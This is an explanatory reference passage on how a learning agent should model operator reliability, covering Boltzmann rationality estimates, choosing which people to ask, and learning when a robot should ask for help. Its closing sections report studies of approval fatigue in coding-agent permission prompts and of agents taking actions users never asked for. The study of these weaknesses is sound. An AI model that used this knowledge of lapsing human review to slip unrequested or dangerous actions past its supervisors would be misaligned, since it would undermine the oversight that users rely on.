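$$P(\text{good}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, a single label can change the odds between two reward functions by at most a factor of 1.5, however large the gap between their Q-values.

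Cui and Niekum suggest another approach for noisy cases, setting α separately for each labelled action according to how well it agrees with the other evidence. This should catch isolated mistakes. But a biased operator's labels agree with each other, so the agent would trust her more.

### Why overstating reliability does lasting harm

Suppose the robot has no idea which way to turn at a junction where a wrong turn carries a penalty of 20. It believes the operator is right 99% of the time, but she is right only 70% of the time. After one answer, it puts the chance of a wrong turn at 1%, so it values even a perfect second opinion at 0.2 at most. If sending a message carries a penalty of 0.5, it will never ask about this junction again. The real chance of a wrong turn is 30%, so a perfect answer would be worth 6. An agent that trusts its operator too much therefore stops collecting the answers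 that could correct it.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove two results in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that explain the first part of this. As the assumed rationality level α rises, the agent's belief concentrates on reward functions that make the person's choice the best one. If the choice was a mistake that lost Δ in reward, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$. For a loss of 1, this bound is 37% at α = 1 and 0.7% at α = 5, so a single mistake can lead the agent to almost rule out the true reward function.

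They also claim that a low α is harmless if the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward function fits her answers as well as any other. That is not quite right, since their proof leaves out the denominator of the answer model. Suppose left is better by 1. At α = 1, a candidate reward function under which left is better by 2 gives the answer "left" a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the true reward function (this reference's own check). Both send the robot left, so the error rarely affects its route. But the robot may come to overestimate the stakes and ask later questions that aren't worth asking.

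In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues compared agents that assumed α = 1 with agents that estimated it. They estimated α by telling a simulated person which reward function to pursue and recording five of her answers for each of four reward functions. When the answers were very noisy, agents that used the estimate did much better than agents that assumed α = 1, and about as well as agents that knew the true value. Assuming too low a value did little harm, which agrees with the later tests by Bajgar and colleagues.

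### Tests with biased and real people

A fitted α can also partly correct for some kinds of bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared too much about immediate rewards, people who noticed only the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting α reduced policy loss for the first two groups, although no value of α describes them exactly. It did not help with optimists, such as an operator who always believes the robot will cross a wet lawn without sinking. An agent with an exact model of the bias often did far better than one with a fitted α.

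Good predictions did not guarantee a good reward estimate. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the fitted model predicted their behaviour closely, but almost equally well under every reward function. A designer who checks only whether the model predicts an operator's answers could miss a poor reward estimate.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models people whose mistakes form a pattern. Its model assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions, so an agent that sees someone make a mistake can expect her to repeat it. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted human behaviour better than the exponential one, but the paper did not test it on reward learning. The paper argues that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot be used to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. Ghosal and colleagues' results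 suggest that this is too pessimistic, because a wrong model with a well-chosen α still produced useful estimates.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a grid. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting α to each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the agent chose which kind of feedback to request.

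Their simulations help explain why. Demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even if they were equally noisy at both. Someone who acts almost at random can do many uninformative things in a demonstration, while a comparison limits her to two options the agent chose to be informative. The usual order, demonstrations and then comparisons, can therefore be wrong for an unskilled operator.

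These results also qualify the advice to underestimate reliability when in doubt. In one simulation, the true α was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and an agent that assumed 1 for both chose the wrong questions. Underestimating α is fairly safe when interpreting an answer, but it can make the agent pass over the kind of question that its operator answers best.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue against using one fixed model of human behaviour for everyone. They want models that vary with the person and the setting, and that change as people learn or tire. For instance, a novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge someone else's attempt, and a doctor may examine a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. They also criticise a benchmark that simulates human irrationality without using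 any human data. Their paper is a call for research and reports no experiments, so it does not show how much an agent would gain from such models.

### Choosing whom to ask

If several people can answer, the agent can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each person a different α, which the agent knows in advance. Freedman and colleagues add a penalty for asking each person and let the agent decide at every step whether to ask or act. They assume that the people all want the same thing and differ only in accuracy.

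A less accurate person can sometimes be more informative than a more accurate one. In one example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. To choose the best conference, the program needs to know whether applied papers have a relevance of 8 or 6. Applied papers are more relevant than the other kind either way, so a professor who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both cases. A less accurate professor makes more mistakes when the two kinds are close in relevance, so the program can learn how far apart they are from how often he is wrong.

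This works only with the right amount of noise. The less accurate professor in the example has an α of 0.01. By this reference's calculation, the program would need about 40,000 of his answers to tell 8 from 6 with reasonable confidence, but only about 25 from a professor with an α of 0.5. It also works only if the answer model is correct. If the professor's errors are slips of the finger, they give the program no information about relevance.

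Freedman and colleagues ran 1,000-step simulations of this task. An agent that chose its professor learned the relevance scores more accurately and earned more than an agent given one at random. One of the three professors answered at random and another almost at random, so the gain probably came mostly from avoiding them. The agent also earned more than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. But these programs relied on the professor with an α of 0.01, so they were a weak baseline.

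In a second application, COVID-19 tests replaced the professors and vaccines replaced the conferences. An agent that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average than the one that chose which tests to use, but it never learned which vaccine worked best.

Later work supports keeping each person's answers separate, so the robot should record who answered. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that one exponential model cannot represent a mixture of people with different values of α. Suppose two operators share the campus desk, one always right and the other guessing. Together they are wrong a quarter of the time whatever the stakes, but under the exponential model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

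### Learning from results when help is useful

An agent can also learn from experience whether human help leads to better results, without a model of the human's answers. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* for a robot that explores unfamiliar places. When the robot gets stuck, a remote operator can give it a point to drive to. Their program learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after help. It also learned when to call the operator, which it tended to do when the robot was unlikely to recover by itself and help was likely to work.

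The first test of the program used simulated novices and experts, based on the behaviour of 27 people in an earlier study. It compared the program with a fixed rule that called for help when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Simulated operator | Area explored with the fixed rule | Area explored with the learned policy | Area per call, fixed rule | Area per call, learned policy |
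|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 199 m² | 232 m² | 8.3 m² | 21.1 m² |
| Novice | 190 m² | 217 m² | 4.7 m² | 16.7 m² |

Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without help to check that the help itself made a difference. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with help.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot while they checked photographs of objects it had found. With the learned policy, the robot explored 678 m² in ten minutes, compared with 596 m² under the fixed rule and 569 m² with no calls. The learned policy also reduced calls from 17 under the fixed rule to 10.7, and raised the share that led to an intervention and further progress from 47% to 63%. People reported the lowest workload with the learned policy and the highest without calls, when they had to notice every problem themselves. Their trust in the robot did not differ reliably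 between the three conditions.

The program does not have to identify why help fails, because a novice's guesses, an expert's bias and an ignored alert all appear as a lack of progress. But it did not adjust to individuals during a mission, and it needs a measurable result. The campus robot can measure whether a suggested route got it out of a hedge, but not whether its operator really minds wheels on the grass, since her answers are the main evidence for that.

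### Approval out of habit

Most of the recent figures on inattentive approval come from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" enough times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an approval rate of 93% for permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%.

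These figures do not show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 prompts in 100 if 97 were harmless. Anthropic, which was arguing for automatic review at the time, acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Approval counts also leave out other kinds of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

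To measure how carefully people review requests, researchers have to include some that people should refuse. According to the blog Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, although the account is second-hand and testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may contain more to object to.

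At the hospital forecourt, an operator who catches 13.6% of wrong proposals and never rejects a right one provides very little protection. Asking her to approve the left turn is worth 0.27 instead of 2. Her approval lowers the chance that the turn is wrong from 10% to 8.8%, but a robot that assumes she is 95% accurate would estimate that chance at 0.6%.

People outside the software industry did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others. By our calculation, an approval multiplied the odds that an action was necessary by only 2.3, while a refusal multiplied the odds that it was unnecessary by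 about 10. An agent should therefore give much more weight to a refusal than to an approval.

The 40.3% is not purely an error rate, because people may welcome help they did not request. They approved an unrequested call to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about their travels only 21% of the time, which suggests that many read the prompts. No real money or data was at stake, and 18 prompts are too few to test how people behave after hundreds.

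Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions that the agent asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, so the number of prompts cannot explain why they approved more. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

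*Let the Agent Do It?* found that even practitioners handled approval requests differently. Some considered each request before approving it, one clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off. An average approval rate combines these habits, so it is a poor estimate of any one operator's accuracy.

Paying attention does not help a supervisor if the question leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, users had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The campus robot would make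 the same mistake if it asked its operator to approve a list of map coordinates without mentioning that the route crosses a lawn.
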